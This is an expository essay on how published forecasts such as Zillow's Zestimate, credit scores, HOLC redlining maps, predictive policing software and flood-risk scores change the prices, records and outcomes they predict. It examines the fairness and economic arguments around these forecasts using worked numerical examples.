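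Digitisation raised the average sale price of minority-owned homes by 5 percent, so owners gained and buyers paid more. The increase was equivalent to 38 percent of the median Black household's wealth.

### A ledger for estimates that are 5 percent too low

The table below lists gains and losses in an imaginary neighbourhood where each home has an underlying value of $200,000 and an estimate of $190,000. The two levels of reliance, 0.1 and 0.5, are the ends of the range Malik and Manzoor suggest for different parts of the market.

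Lenders and tax offices use their own models, so the ledger assumes that those models make the same mistake as the published estimates. It also assumes that the lender caps debt at 80 percent of its valuation of a home and that the neighbourhood makes up a tenth of the town's property value. The town starts with a tax rate of 1 percent and adjusts it to keep its revenue constant.

| Person | What changes | Reliance 0.1 | Reliance 0.5 |
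|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Money from the sale | $1,000 less | $5,000 less |
| Buyer paying cash | Price | $1,000 less | $5,000 less |
| Buyer with a mortgage | Cash needed to buy | $7,000 more | $3,000 more |
| Owner who borrows | Limit on total debt | $8,000 less | $8,000 less |
| Owner in the neighbourhood | Property tax per year | $90 less | $90 less |
| Owner of a $200,000 home elsewhere in town | Property tax per year | $10 more | $10 more |
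| Tenant | Rent per year | $0 to $90 less | $0 to $90 less |

The rows can't be added up, because a lower debt limit isn't a loss of wealth in the way that a lower sale price is.

The buyer gains what the seller loses, so the money stays in the neighbourhood if the buyer is a local tenant and leaves if the buyer is an outside investor. At the higher level of reliance on published estimates, an investor with a correct model could buy a $200,000 house for $195,000, although competition from other such investors would tend to push the price back up, as it did in the counties Raymond studied.

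Buyers with mortgages don't necessarily benefit from the discount. At the lower reliance, the price is $199,000, but the bank lends only 80 percent of $190,000, or $152,000, so the buyer needs $47,000 in cash instead of $40,000. Someone with $40,000 saved can't buy the house, even though it has become cheaper, and a cash buyer may get it instead.

An owner who neither moves nor borrows gains from an estimate that is too low, but saves only $90 a year in taxes. At that rate, it would take about 11 years to make up for a $1,000 loss at sale, and more than 55 years to make up for a $5,000 loss. Owners who sell and buy again on the same street roughly break even, while those who move to a neighbourhood with correct estimates bear the full loss. A buyer who later sells while the estimates are still too low passes the discount on to the next buyer.

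The effect on tenants is the least certain. They save up to $90 a year if the landlord passes on the whole tax cut, but the landlord may well keep it, because rents depend mostly on how many people want to live in the area. Tenants who hope to buy gain from lower prices if they have enough cash. Tenants are worse off if their landlord can't borrow enough to replace the boiler.

If the model repeats its 5 percent mistake at every retraining, the seller's loss settles at about $1,100 if reliance is 0.1 and at $10,000 if it is 0.5.

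The seller's loss can also be compared with the benefit in the Pittsburgh study, if the two are treated as separate effects. In poorer neighbourhoods, less uncertainty raised the average seller's profit by 4.78 percent. At the average reliance of 0.15, a single 5 percent error costs the seller of a $200,000 home $1,500, so the gain would offset the loss only if the profit was at least $31,000 to begin with. At a reliance of 0.5, the loss is $5,000, and the profit would have to be about $105,000, more than half the value of the home.

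## Other forecasts that change the people and places they describe

Lenders, police forces and property websites use or publish forecasts that can change later events, much as a Zestimate can change a sale price. Some of these forecasts change the outcome they predict, while others change only the records used to train the next model. The evidence ranges from a theoretical argument about credit scores to a randomised experiment on flood warnings.

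### Credit scores

A credit score forecasts whether a person will repay a loan, and lenders use it to set the interest rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe how such a forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts. Lenders charge more interest to people the model predicts are likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Suppose a group of similar people each borrow $20,000 over five years. The monthly payment is about $406 at 8 percent interest and about $508 at 18 percent. Suppose also that, at some point during the loan, 6 percent of the group would be unable to pay $406 a month and 10 percent would be unable to pay $508 (these default rates are invented). A lender that predicts 6 percent defaults and charges 8 percent interest is right. So is a lender that predicts 10 percent defaults and charges 18 percent, although four in every hundred of its borrowers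 default only because of the higher rate. Both forecasts can come true, unlike in the linear house-price example, where only one estimate could, so a lender can't tell from its accuracy which forecast is better for borrowers.

A rival that charged 8 percent could win the second lender's customers, which would limit the damage. But if the rival buys the same score, it will probably make the same forecast.

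The second lender would also misjudge a rate cut if it relied on its records. Because 10 percent of its borrowers defaulted, a loan at 8 percent interest would look unprofitable, even though only 6 percent would default at that rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this kind of error grows with how strongly people respond and with the difference between the old and new models' predictions.

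Charging people with low credit scores a higher interest rate plausibly makes them more likely to default, but the size of this effect is harder to establish because they would default more often at any rate. As evidence, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite Gustavo Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013), a theoretical model of companies' ratings that doesn't measure the effect on households. They also show that forecasts that come in steps can help. If a lender charges one rate to people who score 620 or more and a higher rate to everyone else, applicants who score 619 and 621 are nearly alike but pay different rates. A jump in defaults just below the cutoff would be evidence that the higher rate caused it.

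A refused application causes a different problem, because the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose a lender turns away 1,000 people because it expects 30 percent of them to default, when only 10 percent would have. It lends to none of them, so its own repayment records cannot reveal the error. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) names lending, hiring and college admissions as areas where a decision determines which outcomes the model learns from.

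House-price data have similar gaps, because withdrawn listings and collapsed purchases leave no sale price.

### The redlining maps

Between 1935 and 1940 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that refinanced mortgages during the Depression, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 American cities by lending risk. Its staff consulted local lenders and estate agents. The grades ran from A, shown on maps in green, to D, shown in red. Black neighbourhoods overwhelmingly received a D.

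If lenders avoided the red areas, owners there couldn't borrow for repairs and buyers couldn't get mortgages, so prices would fall and the areas would become the poor risks that the graders had predicted. This is hard for researchers to test because the graders drew their lines where neighbourhoods already differed, so a gap across a line today could have existed before the map.

Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, compared homes and residents within a quarter of a mile of each side of the lines between areas with different HOLC grades. They compared the gaps across these lines with gaps across other boundaries, where neighbourhoods had differed in similar ways before the maps but the HOLC had drawn no line. They also separately examined lines that earlier neighbourhood differences did not predict, some of which the graders may have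 drawn just to close off a shape on the map. They concluded that the maps lowered home ownership, house values and rents on the lower-graded side and increased racial segregation in later decades.

The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so Aaronson and colleagues ran a second test comparing cities on either side of that cutoff. They reached broadly similar conclusions.

*Race, Risk, and the Emergence of Federal Redlining* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2020) disputes how much the maps mattered. It estimates that racial bias in drawing them explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-graded areas. Most of these households already lived in distressed neighbourhoods, where earlier discrimination had pushed them. This finding concerns how the graders made the forecast and doesn't show that the forecast was harmless, because an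 accurate map of a neighbourhood's disadvantage can still deter lenders and deepen that disadvantage.

A second study, *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021), examines the mechanism. It found that the HOLC lent widely to Black owners and in neighbourhoods that its maps later marked in red. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages against default, did exclude such neighbourhoods. But it had done so from the start, using its own data, and where it insured mortgages hardly changed after the HOLC drew its maps.

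This offers another explanation for the gaps at the boundaries. If the FHA and the HOLC separated the same streets, the FHA could have caused a gap that widened after 1940. The comparison of cities is some evidence against that, since the FHA also operated in cities too small for a map, but the comparison covers only cities near the 40,000 cutoff. There is good evidence that federal agencies' judgements about districts cut off credit, but how much of the later decline came from the HOLC's maps in particular is still disputed.

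### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police commanders send patrols there. The patrols record the crimes they come across, and the software learns from those records, which reflect both where crime occurs and where the police have been.

Ensign and colleagues model predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send their one officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The officer discovers crimes at the district's true rate, so the only flaw in the data is that the police record nothing in the district the officer doesn't visit.

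If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, including 95 to 5.

If A has a crime rate of 10 percent and B of 11 percent, B should receive 52.4 percent of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually receives all of them. With *n* for the number of records and λ for the crime rate, B's expected share of new records is

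$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

B gets 52.4 percent of new records when it has 50 percent of the existing ones, 62.3 percent when it has 60 percent, and 90.8 percent when it has 90 percent. Its share of new records always exceeds its share of existing ones, so its share of the total keeps rising.

That theorem describes the very long run, and the process can be extremely slow. Ignoring chance, A's records grow only as fast as B's raised to the power 10/11. If each district started with one record, B would need about 30 billion records to hold 90 percent of the total. Between districts this similar, old records and early luck matter far more than the slight difference in crime. The process is much faster when the crime rates differ more and the software stops using old records.

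Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case with data from Oakland, California, in which each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. They compared the districts with the most recorded incidents (609) and the second most (379) with a randomly chosen district (7). Based on health surveys of drug use, these districts had an estimated 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day respectively. The random district had almost two-thirds as much drug use as the top one but about 1 percent as many records.

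The table gives the top district's share in each comparison. The last column applies the researchers' formula to the case where crimes that residents report count as much as those that patrols discover.

| Compared with | Share of starting records | Correct share of patrols | Long run, discovered crimes only | Long run, with reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-highest district | 61.6% | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
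| Random district | 98.9% | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Residents' reports reduce the error from around 40 percentage points to between 3 and 5, because people can report a crime no matter where the patrol is. This assumes that their reports reflect the true crime rate in every district. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes received fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate.

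Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, again with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent. The officer records about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. Keeping 10 percent of A's records and 90 percent of B's leaves 9 and 9.9, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

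The researchers also tried this on PredPol, a commercial system, by filtering its input data. In 300 simulated year-long runs, the forecasts from unfiltered data fluctuated wildly and missed the correct ratio. The forecasts from filtered data stayed close to that ratio but were very noisy.

Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if the model's generous assumptions don't hold. If officers in one district stop more people for the same behaviour, the records overstate crime there even after the correction. The model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime, although deterrence is a main reason for sending them.

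Evidence from real patrols is limited. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues (2018) in which an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The trial did not test the feedback model's prediction that patrols become more concentrated over the years.

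The useful comparison is still with human analysts, because police also chose patrol areas from past crime records before they had predictive software. In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found similar feedback in traditional hotspot policing. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it could do worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies of other cities had found.

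Police forces have abandoned some of these systems and kept others. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Baltimore adopted predictive models around 2018, and Semsar and colleagues report that its police now use AI tools more than before. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned using profiling alone to forecast that a particular person will commit a crime, but the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places.

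### Flood scores on property listings

A flood forecast on a property website can lower a house's price without changing its risk of flooding. The best evidence comes from an experiment by the website Redfin, which reports running it from October 12, 2020 to January 3, 2021. Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024) analysed the results in *Expecting Climate Change*. Redfin randomly assigned 17.5 million users to see either flood information for every home they viewed or the usual page without it. The information consisted of a score from 1 to 10 and the chance of flooding over 30 years, both calculated by First Street, then a non-profit organisation.

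The users who saw the scores were no more or less likely to make an offer overall, but some chose different homes. Among people who had been looking at high-risk homes, the warning lowered the average flood risk of the homes they viewed by 12 percent after two months. They made offers on homes with scores about 57 percent lower than those the control group chose. They looked for homes of the same price and size as before, but accepted less walkable neighbourhoods. Redfin had placed the information roughly two-thirds of the way down the page, so the response doesn't seem to depend on a prominent warning.

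Fairweather and colleagues measured the effect on prices by comparing homes that, by chance, had different shares of viewers who could see the scores. A high-risk home sold for 1.7 percent (about $7,000) less if all of its Redfin viewers saw the scores than if none did. Less risky homes sold for around $4,000 more, as some buyers switched to them. One of the researchers worked for Redfin and another used to, but the random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the Zestimate studies.

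The experiment included only about 8 percent of the market. Fairweather and colleagues calculate that if the effect grew in proportion to the share of buyers informed, informing every buyer would lower the price of a high-risk home by about 21 percent, or $85,000. That figure is much less certain than the experimental result. The drop could be smaller, because buyers who don't mind flood risk would step in as prices fell. It could also be larger, because a seller who needs only one uninformed buyer may lose little until most buyers have seen the score. The researchers note that $85,000 is close to the average flood damage of $66,000 under the federal insurance programme, but $66,000 is the cost once a flood has happened. A home with a 50 percent chance of one such flood in 30 years has an expected cost of $33,000.

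*The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure* (Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu, 2026) uses later data, from a market in which the scores were widely available. It compares homes on either side of the cutoffs between First Street's risk categories. Homes labelled "extreme" sold for 3.3 percent less than those labelled "severe" and took a week longer to sell. This is the effect of one step on the scale, so the total effect could be larger, but the result doesn't confirm the 21 percent.

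A lower price can be the right result. Suppose a house sells for $400,000 to a buyer who doesn't know that it will suffer an average of $800 a year in flood damage. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of that damage is $800 / 0.05 = $16,000, so the buyer has overpaid by that amount. An accurate flood-risk score moves this loss to the seller. It also lets people who couldn't cope with a flood choose another house, and gives owners a reason to protect theirs. But if the score is wrong and the house is safe, the seller gets $16,000 less than the house is worth.

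Even accurate flood-risk scores can draw lower-income buyers to riskier homes. Billings and colleagues found that buyers of homes in the "extreme" category had 5.3 percent lower incomes, mainly because the price drop attracted them rather than because they minded flooding less. The discount compensates them on average, but they may have less money to fall back on if their home floods.

A house-price model that leaves out flood risk can also spread the discount to nearby homes on higher ground, through its comparable sales.

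### Zillow removes the scores

Zillow removed First Street's climate risk scores from its listings in November 2025, a little over a year after introducing them, and replaced them with a link to First Street's website (Garza, 2025, *Zillow Quietly Removes Climate Risk Scores From Listings*). The California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies listings to Zillow, had objected. It told Real Estate News (2025) that some homes had a very high projected chance of flooding despite no floods for decades. It also asked Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com to remove the flood probabilities and maps, but accepted links and plain scores.

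A few high-scoring homes that stayed dry don't prove the model wrong. If the true chance of a flood within 30 years is 90 percent, about one such home in ten will stay dry. Future risk may also be higher than past risk. If most of the homes with very high scores had stayed dry, that would be stronger evidence against the model.

A better reason to doubt the scores for individual homes is that climate-risk models become less reliable at smaller scales, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026). It cites a Bloomberg News comparison in which First Street's 2020 flood estimates for Los Angeles agreed with an academic team's only a quarter of the time. Another reason is that the scores come without a margin of error, whereas the Zestimate comes with a range. Still, Bloomberg Government's *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals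 Limits of Data* (2025) calls ratings of this kind a big improvement on federal flood maps, which are often outdated.

In April 2026 members of Congress urged Zillow, its competitors and the California listing service to keep climate-risk information available to buyers, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casten (2026). But Nebraska sued First Street in August, and Florida did so on October 23. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that inflated scores have forced owners to accept lower prices, and that First Street refuses as a rule to change a score when an owner disputes it. The state accepts that every prediction model makes errors and objects mainly that First Street doesn't disclose its model's limits. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, shares some of the concern about First Street's marketing but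 told Bloomberg that such lawsuits could discourage companies from publishing climate-risk data at all.

### Changed outcomes and distorted records

Checking forecasts against outcomes gives too much credit to self-fulfilling forecasts and too little to self-defeating ones. A lender's forecast of default can look accurate because it harmed the borrower, by leading to a high interest rate that caused the default. If an owner installs barriers because of a flood score, the damage will be lower than predicted, and the score can look wrong even though it was useful. If patrols deter burglars, a correct forecast of burglaries will also appear to have failed, and police may withdraw the patrols once the model is retrained on the new records.

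In the urn model, the forecasts don't change the crime rates, which stay at 10 and 11 percent. Only the records drift away from the true rates, so Ensign and colleagues can recover those rates by reweighting the records. Reweighting can't undo a default at 18 percent interest or a sale price that a high Zestimate raised, because these are real events rather than errors in the records.

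## Why fairness is at issue when no person is scored

Unlike a credit score, which describes the borrower who will pay the interest, a house-price model describes a house. It needs no data on anyone's race, and Zillow's estimate, the Zestimate, is not a decision to accept or refuse anyone. Every visitor to the site sees the same figure for a given house, so it isn't obvious who could complain of unfair treatment.

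Data about objects can still depend on the people who collect it. Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in drivers' phones to detect potholes. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, so the app covered their roads better.

Data about objects can also affect people. European data-protection guidance treats a house's value as information about an object when someone uses it to illustrate prices in a district, but as personal data when a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes. Data can relate to a person through content, purpose or likely effect on that person's interests. *The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) argues that guidance and court rulings this broad could plausibly turn everything into personal data. One house's sale price might then count as data about the neighbour whose estimate it lowers. The average price in a district, however, identifies nobody and gets no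 such protection, although it can affect everyone who lives there. Scholars discuss this gap as a question of group privacy.

### What fairness tests require

The usual fairness tests assume a person with a score, a label for that person's group and often a decision that follows from the score. Three common tests compare groups. With *A* for the group, *z* for the estimate and *p* for the sale price, they are

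$$\text{independence: } z \perp A \qquad \text{separation: } z \perp A \mid p \qquad \text{calibration: } p \perp A \mid z$$

The sign ⊥ means "does not depend on", and "| *p*" means "among homes with the same sale price".

Independence requires estimates to have the same distribution in both groups, so even a model that predicted every price perfectly would fail if the groups' homes sold for different prices. Separation requires homes that sell for the same price to get similar estimates across groups, and calibration requires homes with the same estimate to sell for similar prices across groups. Both separation and calibration use the sale price as the correct value, although the estimate may have changed it.

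Sellers in two neighbourhoods can therefore lose different amounts even when the model's errors are the same in both. Suppose a model repeats a mistake at every retraining, and its estimates settle at 5 percent below sale prices in both neighbourhoods. Comparing the errors would show no difference. But if reliance on the estimates is 0.1 in one neighbourhood and 0.5 in the other, sellers lose about 0.6 percent of their homes' underlying value in the first and almost 5 percent in the second.

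Assigning houses to racial groups is another difficulty, because a house has no race. Almajed and colleagues gave each house in their San Antonio data the majority group of its census tract. When they counted only race, 226,164 of the 232,057 houses fell in the White-majority group. When they required a non-Hispanic White majority, only 66,693 did. The second definition moved about 159,000 houses to the other group and changed the models' measured bias, although the price estimates stayed the same. Under either definition, a Black owner's house in a mostly non-Hispanic White tract counts as part of the White group.

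Some fairness tests also need a decision to assess. Equal opportunity, for example, requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group. A bank that uses a house-price model can apply this test to its loan decisions, but the test leaves out applicants' neighbours who did not apply for a loan, even if the estimated value of their homes fell.

*Individual* fairness avoids group labels. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) proposes that similar individuals should get similar treatment. Applied to houses *i* and *j*, the rule would be

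$$|z_i - z_j| \le K \times d(i,j)$$

where *d* measures how different the houses are and *K* sets how many dollars each unit of difference may add. The result depends almost entirely on *d*. Take the earlier example of identical houses that sell for $240,000 beside a park and $160,000 beside a motorway. If *d* ignores location, the rule demands similar estimates for both, which would be badly wrong. If *d* includes location, the rule can permit a large gap between neighbourhoods even when part of it comes from the model's mistakes. A model that undervalues every house in one neighbourhood by 5 percent could pass, because similar houses there still get similar estimates. *Fairness Through Awareness* also notes that locally fair solutions do not generally add up to a fair whole.

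Fairness tests for property-tax models suit house prices better because they compare cheap homes with expensive ones, as Acevedo Villena et al. and Smith et al. do, and so need no group label or decision about a person. But these tests also take sale prices as given, so they can't detect whether a published estimate has already lowered a home's sale price.

### How an address stands in for race and income

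In an invented city, 50,000 Black and 50,000 White households live in two districts of equal size. Similar homes sell for $160,000 in the first district and $240,000 in the second. A model whose only input is the district estimates exactly those prices.

If 90 percent of households in the first district and 10 percent in the second are Black, the average estimate is $168,000 for Black households' homes and $232,000 for White households' homes. Someone who guessed a household's race from its address alone would be right nine times in ten. If both districts were half Black, both averages would be $200,000. The model is the same in both cases and never uses race. The same arithmetic applies to income where rich and poor households live apart.

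Deleting the address from the data would be a poor remedy. The model would then estimate $200,000 for every home and be wrong by $40,000 on each. Other inputs would also carry some of the information in the address. Almajed and colleagues note, for example, that over half of Black and Latino households rent, compared with about 27 percent of non-Hispanic White ones, so a neighbourhood's share of renters is a clue to its racial and ethnic makeup.

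*The Fair Housing Question* (Larsen, 2026) quotes a warning to estate agents from Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, that phrases such as "good school" and "safe area" can act as proxies for protected groups when agents use AI tools. He adds that the tools process the same words differently depending on the client's profile. This is closer to ordinary discrimination than anything the Zestimate does, because two clients can get different answers to the same question.

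The complaint that house-price models are unfair depends on how their estimates affect people once they are published. A link between the estimates and race doesn't by itself make them unfair, because buyers pay for location and a model that ignored it would be misleading.

### Harm that a check of the model misses

Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) argue in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that fairness research concentrates on a system's inputs and outputs and so misses much of the harm that begins after the system is released. Their main example is the traffic app Waze, which could offer all its users equally good routes and still fill residential streets with cars. The residents may not use the app, and Waze has no explicit channel for their complaints.

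Owners near a mispriced sale are in a similar position to those residents. Zillow can measure whether its estimates are equally accurate for different groups of sellers, but that measurement won't include a neighbour who gets a smaller loan two years later.

Overdorf and colleagues list other externalities of such systems, including errors that fall mainly on minorities and experiments whose risks fall on users and their surroundings. People who happened to list their homes around the dates of Zillow's 2019 revisions bore some of the risk that a new version would be worse, although the revisions weren't deliberate experiments on homeowners.

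They also argue that spreading a bad outcome equally doesn't make it just. If Uber matched drivers and passengers without racial bias but kept wages low, all drivers would have the same chance of low pay. Likewise, a house-price model that undervalued Black and White neighbourhoods by the same 5 percent would pass many tests of fairness between groups, but sellers in both would lose money.

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), a longer paper by the same researchers, formalises the argument. It distinguishes what a program has to do from what people want to happen in the world. A program that meets a fair specification can still have unfair results if the specification leaves out relevant facts about the world. For instance, Airbnb could treat all its guests equally and still disrupt the housing of people who never use it.

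Write *B* for the true benefit of a system to society and *B̂* for the provider's version of it. Let θ\* be the design that a well-meaning provider picks using *B̂*, and θ° the one it would pick using *B*. The externality is then

$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ)$$

The invented figures below show how a provider that counts only its users can go wrong.

| Version of the model | Benefit to users | Effect on non-users | Total |
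|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100,000 | −$40,000 | $60,000 |
| Second | $90,000 | −$5,000 | $85,000 |

The provider picks the first version, so Δ*B* is $60,000 − $85,000, or −$25,000. Kulynych and colleagues show that, for some benefit functions, this loss grows roughly with the square of a small error in *B̂*. Halving the error would then cut the loss by about three quarters.

The definition is easier to understand than to apply, because somebody has to put everyone's gains and losses on one scale. Kulynych and colleagues accept that no function can capture every human need. Their detailed cases also concern traffic and credit scores. These cases show that a fairness test can miss harm to non-users, but measuring that harm in housing requires housing data.

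"POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies" proposes tools that let affected people respond to such harm from outside the system, since some providers profit from the harm and not every provider will fix it. One example is Leonia, New Jersey, a town beside a bridge into New York City. The paper estimates that Waze starts sending drivers through Leonia when the highway slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could increase the travel time on selected streets by up to 75 percent, it could keep those drivers out until the highway slowed to 19 miles per hour, but residents' own trips would also be slower.

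Homeowners can correct the records of their own homes, but they can't change what a neighbour's house sold for or which sales a house-price model uses.

### The argument in four steps

The case that house-price models can be unfair, even though they score no one, has four steps. Each needs different evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates affect sale prices | Price changes after revisions unrelated to the houses | Fairly well, from three cities in 2019 |
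| Prices and valuations affect wealth, credit and taxes | Sale proceeds, lending rules and tax bills | Very well |
| Errors gather in some neighbourhoods | The size and direction of errors over several retrainings | Fairly well for size, poorly for direction |
| The people affected did not choose the model and can hardly appeal | Who can see, correct or contest an estimate | Well for neighbours, less well for borrowers and taxpayers |

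The same fall in home value reduces some households' wealth by a larger share than others'. According to Brown and Engler, White households hold 43 percent of their wealth as housing equity, and Black and Hispanic households hold almost 60 percent. Suppose two households each have $80,000 of housing equity, which is 60 percent of the first household's wealth and 43 percent of the second's. If each home loses $3,000 in value, the first household loses about 2.3 percent of its wealth and the second about 1.6 percent.

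The third step is the weakest. Most studies find larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods, but these errors lower prices only if the estimates there are mostly too low, and they keep doing so only if the model repeats the mistake. *AI in Property Valuation* (Engler and Brown, 2023), a shorter article by the same researchers, states that automated valuation models (AVMs) overvalue homes in communities of colour as often as they undervalue them. If that is right, the average seller there loses little or nothing on price, although individual sellers can still lose.

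The argument is stronger for credit, because scattered valuation errors reduce lending even when they average zero. Tax assessments usually err in the other direction, by valuing cheap homes too high.

The fourth step doesn't depend on comparisons between groups. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to such comparisons. He now thinks that a model's statistical properties reveal little about what happens to people. A decision can also wrong people if they get no explanation and have no way to appeal. A scandal over a system that accused people of welfare fraud brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

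A Zestimate is an opinion published by a private company, Zillow, and is much less serious than an accusation of fraud. A right of appeal matters most where a valuation is binding, as in property tax, and owners can already appeal those valuations. Borrowers can ask a lender to reconsider an appraisal. But Brown and Engler point out that most providers of automated valuation models don't disclose their inputs or describe their methods precisely, which makes errors harder to find and contest. Neighbours have even less to go on, because their own records may be correct and the mistake may be in somebody else's sale.

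Narayanan also warns that statistics can't determine how strongly to correct a disparity, because any correction favours some people's needs over others'. Even perfect evidence for all four steps therefore wouldn't settle how strong a correction should be.

### The model only reports the market

Defenders of house-price models can argue that the models measure low prices but do not cause them. If buyers pay less in one neighbourhood, an accurate estimate has to be lower there. Raising it to be fair could lead a bank to lend more than the house would sell for, or a tax office to overcharge the owner. On this view, people who object to low prices should blame prejudiced buyers or governments that neglected the area.

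The 2019 revisions are the best evidence that house-price models affect prices as well as measure them. The revisions changed the estimates while the houses stayed the same, and prices moved partly in line with the new estimates.

But that reply applies only to errors. In the linear example, an estimate equal to the underlying value leaves the sale price unchanged. Engler and Brown are right that perfectly accurate estimates would still reflect today's discrimination, but such estimates would not have lowered the price. The discrimination they reflect would be a better reason to question how institutions use them, for example when a lender ties credit to an estimate.

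### A lower price helps the buyer

The buyer gains every dollar that the seller loses on the price. Over half of Black and Latino households rent, so they have no home that could lose value, and many would like to buy one. Counting only owners' losses favours people who already have property. Low estimates might reduce inequality between owners and tenants.

A low estimate doesn't always harm the neighbourhood, because it can let a local tenant buy a home for less. But when an outside investor buys, the gain goes to someone outside the neighbourhood, and a tenant who needs a mortgage may not gain at all if the lender's model also undervalues the home.

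Buyers lose where estimates are too high. So although the objection changes who has grounds to complain in a given neighbourhood, there is usually someone who does.

### Price effects cancel out

Economists have a more general objection. A new bakery may force an older one to cut its prices, but few people think it owes the older one compensation. This effect is a pecuniary externality, meaning that it reaches others only through prices. In *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) credit Tibor Scitovsky with showing in 1954 that such effects don't prevent a market from being efficient. A market is efficient when no change could make one person better off without making another worse off.

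Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain why a small price change transfers money between buyers and sellers but causes negligible loss through cancelled sales. If ten similar homes each sell for $1,500 less, the sellers lose $15,000 and the buyers gain $15,000. Some owners may also decide not to sell, but each of them loses less than $1,500 by staying, because the old price was less than $1,500 above the lowest they would accept. If prices fell by $150 instead, the transfer would be a tenth as large. About a tenth as many owners would withdraw, and each would lose about a tenth as much, so their total loss would be about a hundredth as large.

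Even if this reasoning holds, it concerns efficiency and not fairness, since a transfer from a poor seller to a rich investor also adds up to zero. Greenwald and Stiglitz call the distributional consequences of price changes important. The bakery example shows that some transfers are acceptable, but the bakery's owner lowers prices by selling bread that people want, whereas a mistaken estimate lowers them without offering anything in return. Homeowners can reasonably be expected to accept losses when buyers' tastes change, but less reasonably when a company makes an error.

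### When price effects do not cancel out

The efficiency argument also assumes conditions that housing doesn't meet. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that price effects cause real losses or gains when people lack information or can't insure against risks, as in practically every economy. Some tax or subsidy could then generally make everyone better off.

In a numerical example from Lee and Zeckhauser, two groups of people produce different goods and can't insure each other. They must decide in advance how much to make in each of two equally likely futures. When each group chooses for itself, both reach an expected satisfaction of 1.2091 on the model's scale. If everyone took somewhat more risk, both would reach 1.2106, a gain of only about 0.1 percent. In a second example, everyone gains by taking less risk. The inefficiency is therefore real, but it can be small, and it is hard to predict whether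 people will take too much risk or too little.

*Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions* (Dávila and Korinek, 2016) identifies two reasons the gains and losses from a price change can fail to cancel out. One arises when people can't insure against risks and so value the same dollar differently. A seller with an urgent medical bill may need $1,500 far more than the investor who saves that amount by paying less for the house.

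The other arises when borrowing limits depend on prices, as they do in mortgage lending. Dávila and Korinek express its size as a product of three quantities. For a neighbour's credit, a rough equivalent is

$$\text{loss} \approx \mu \times L \times \Delta z$$

Here Δ*z* is the fall in the neighbour's valuation, *L* is the share of the valuation that the lender will lend, and μ is what an extra dollar of credit is worth to the neighbour beyond its cost.

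Suppose a house sells for $10,000 too little and is one of five comparables averaged to value the house next door. The neighbour's valuation falls by $2,000, and if debt is capped at 80 percent of the valuation, the neighbour can borrow $1,600 less. The neighbour wanted to borrow up to the limit to repair the roof, and each dollar of repairs would have prevented $1.40 of damage. Leaving $1,600 of the work undone therefore costs the neighbour 0.40 × $1,600, or $640. No one gains from this loss, whereas the $10,000 lost by the seller of the first house went to its buyer.

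For a neighbour with savings or unused credit, μ is zero and so is the loss. If a sale affects forty estimates but only two of the owners are at their credit limit, the total loss is $1,280. The total therefore depends on how many owners are at their limit, and such owners are more common where households have little wealth outside their homes.

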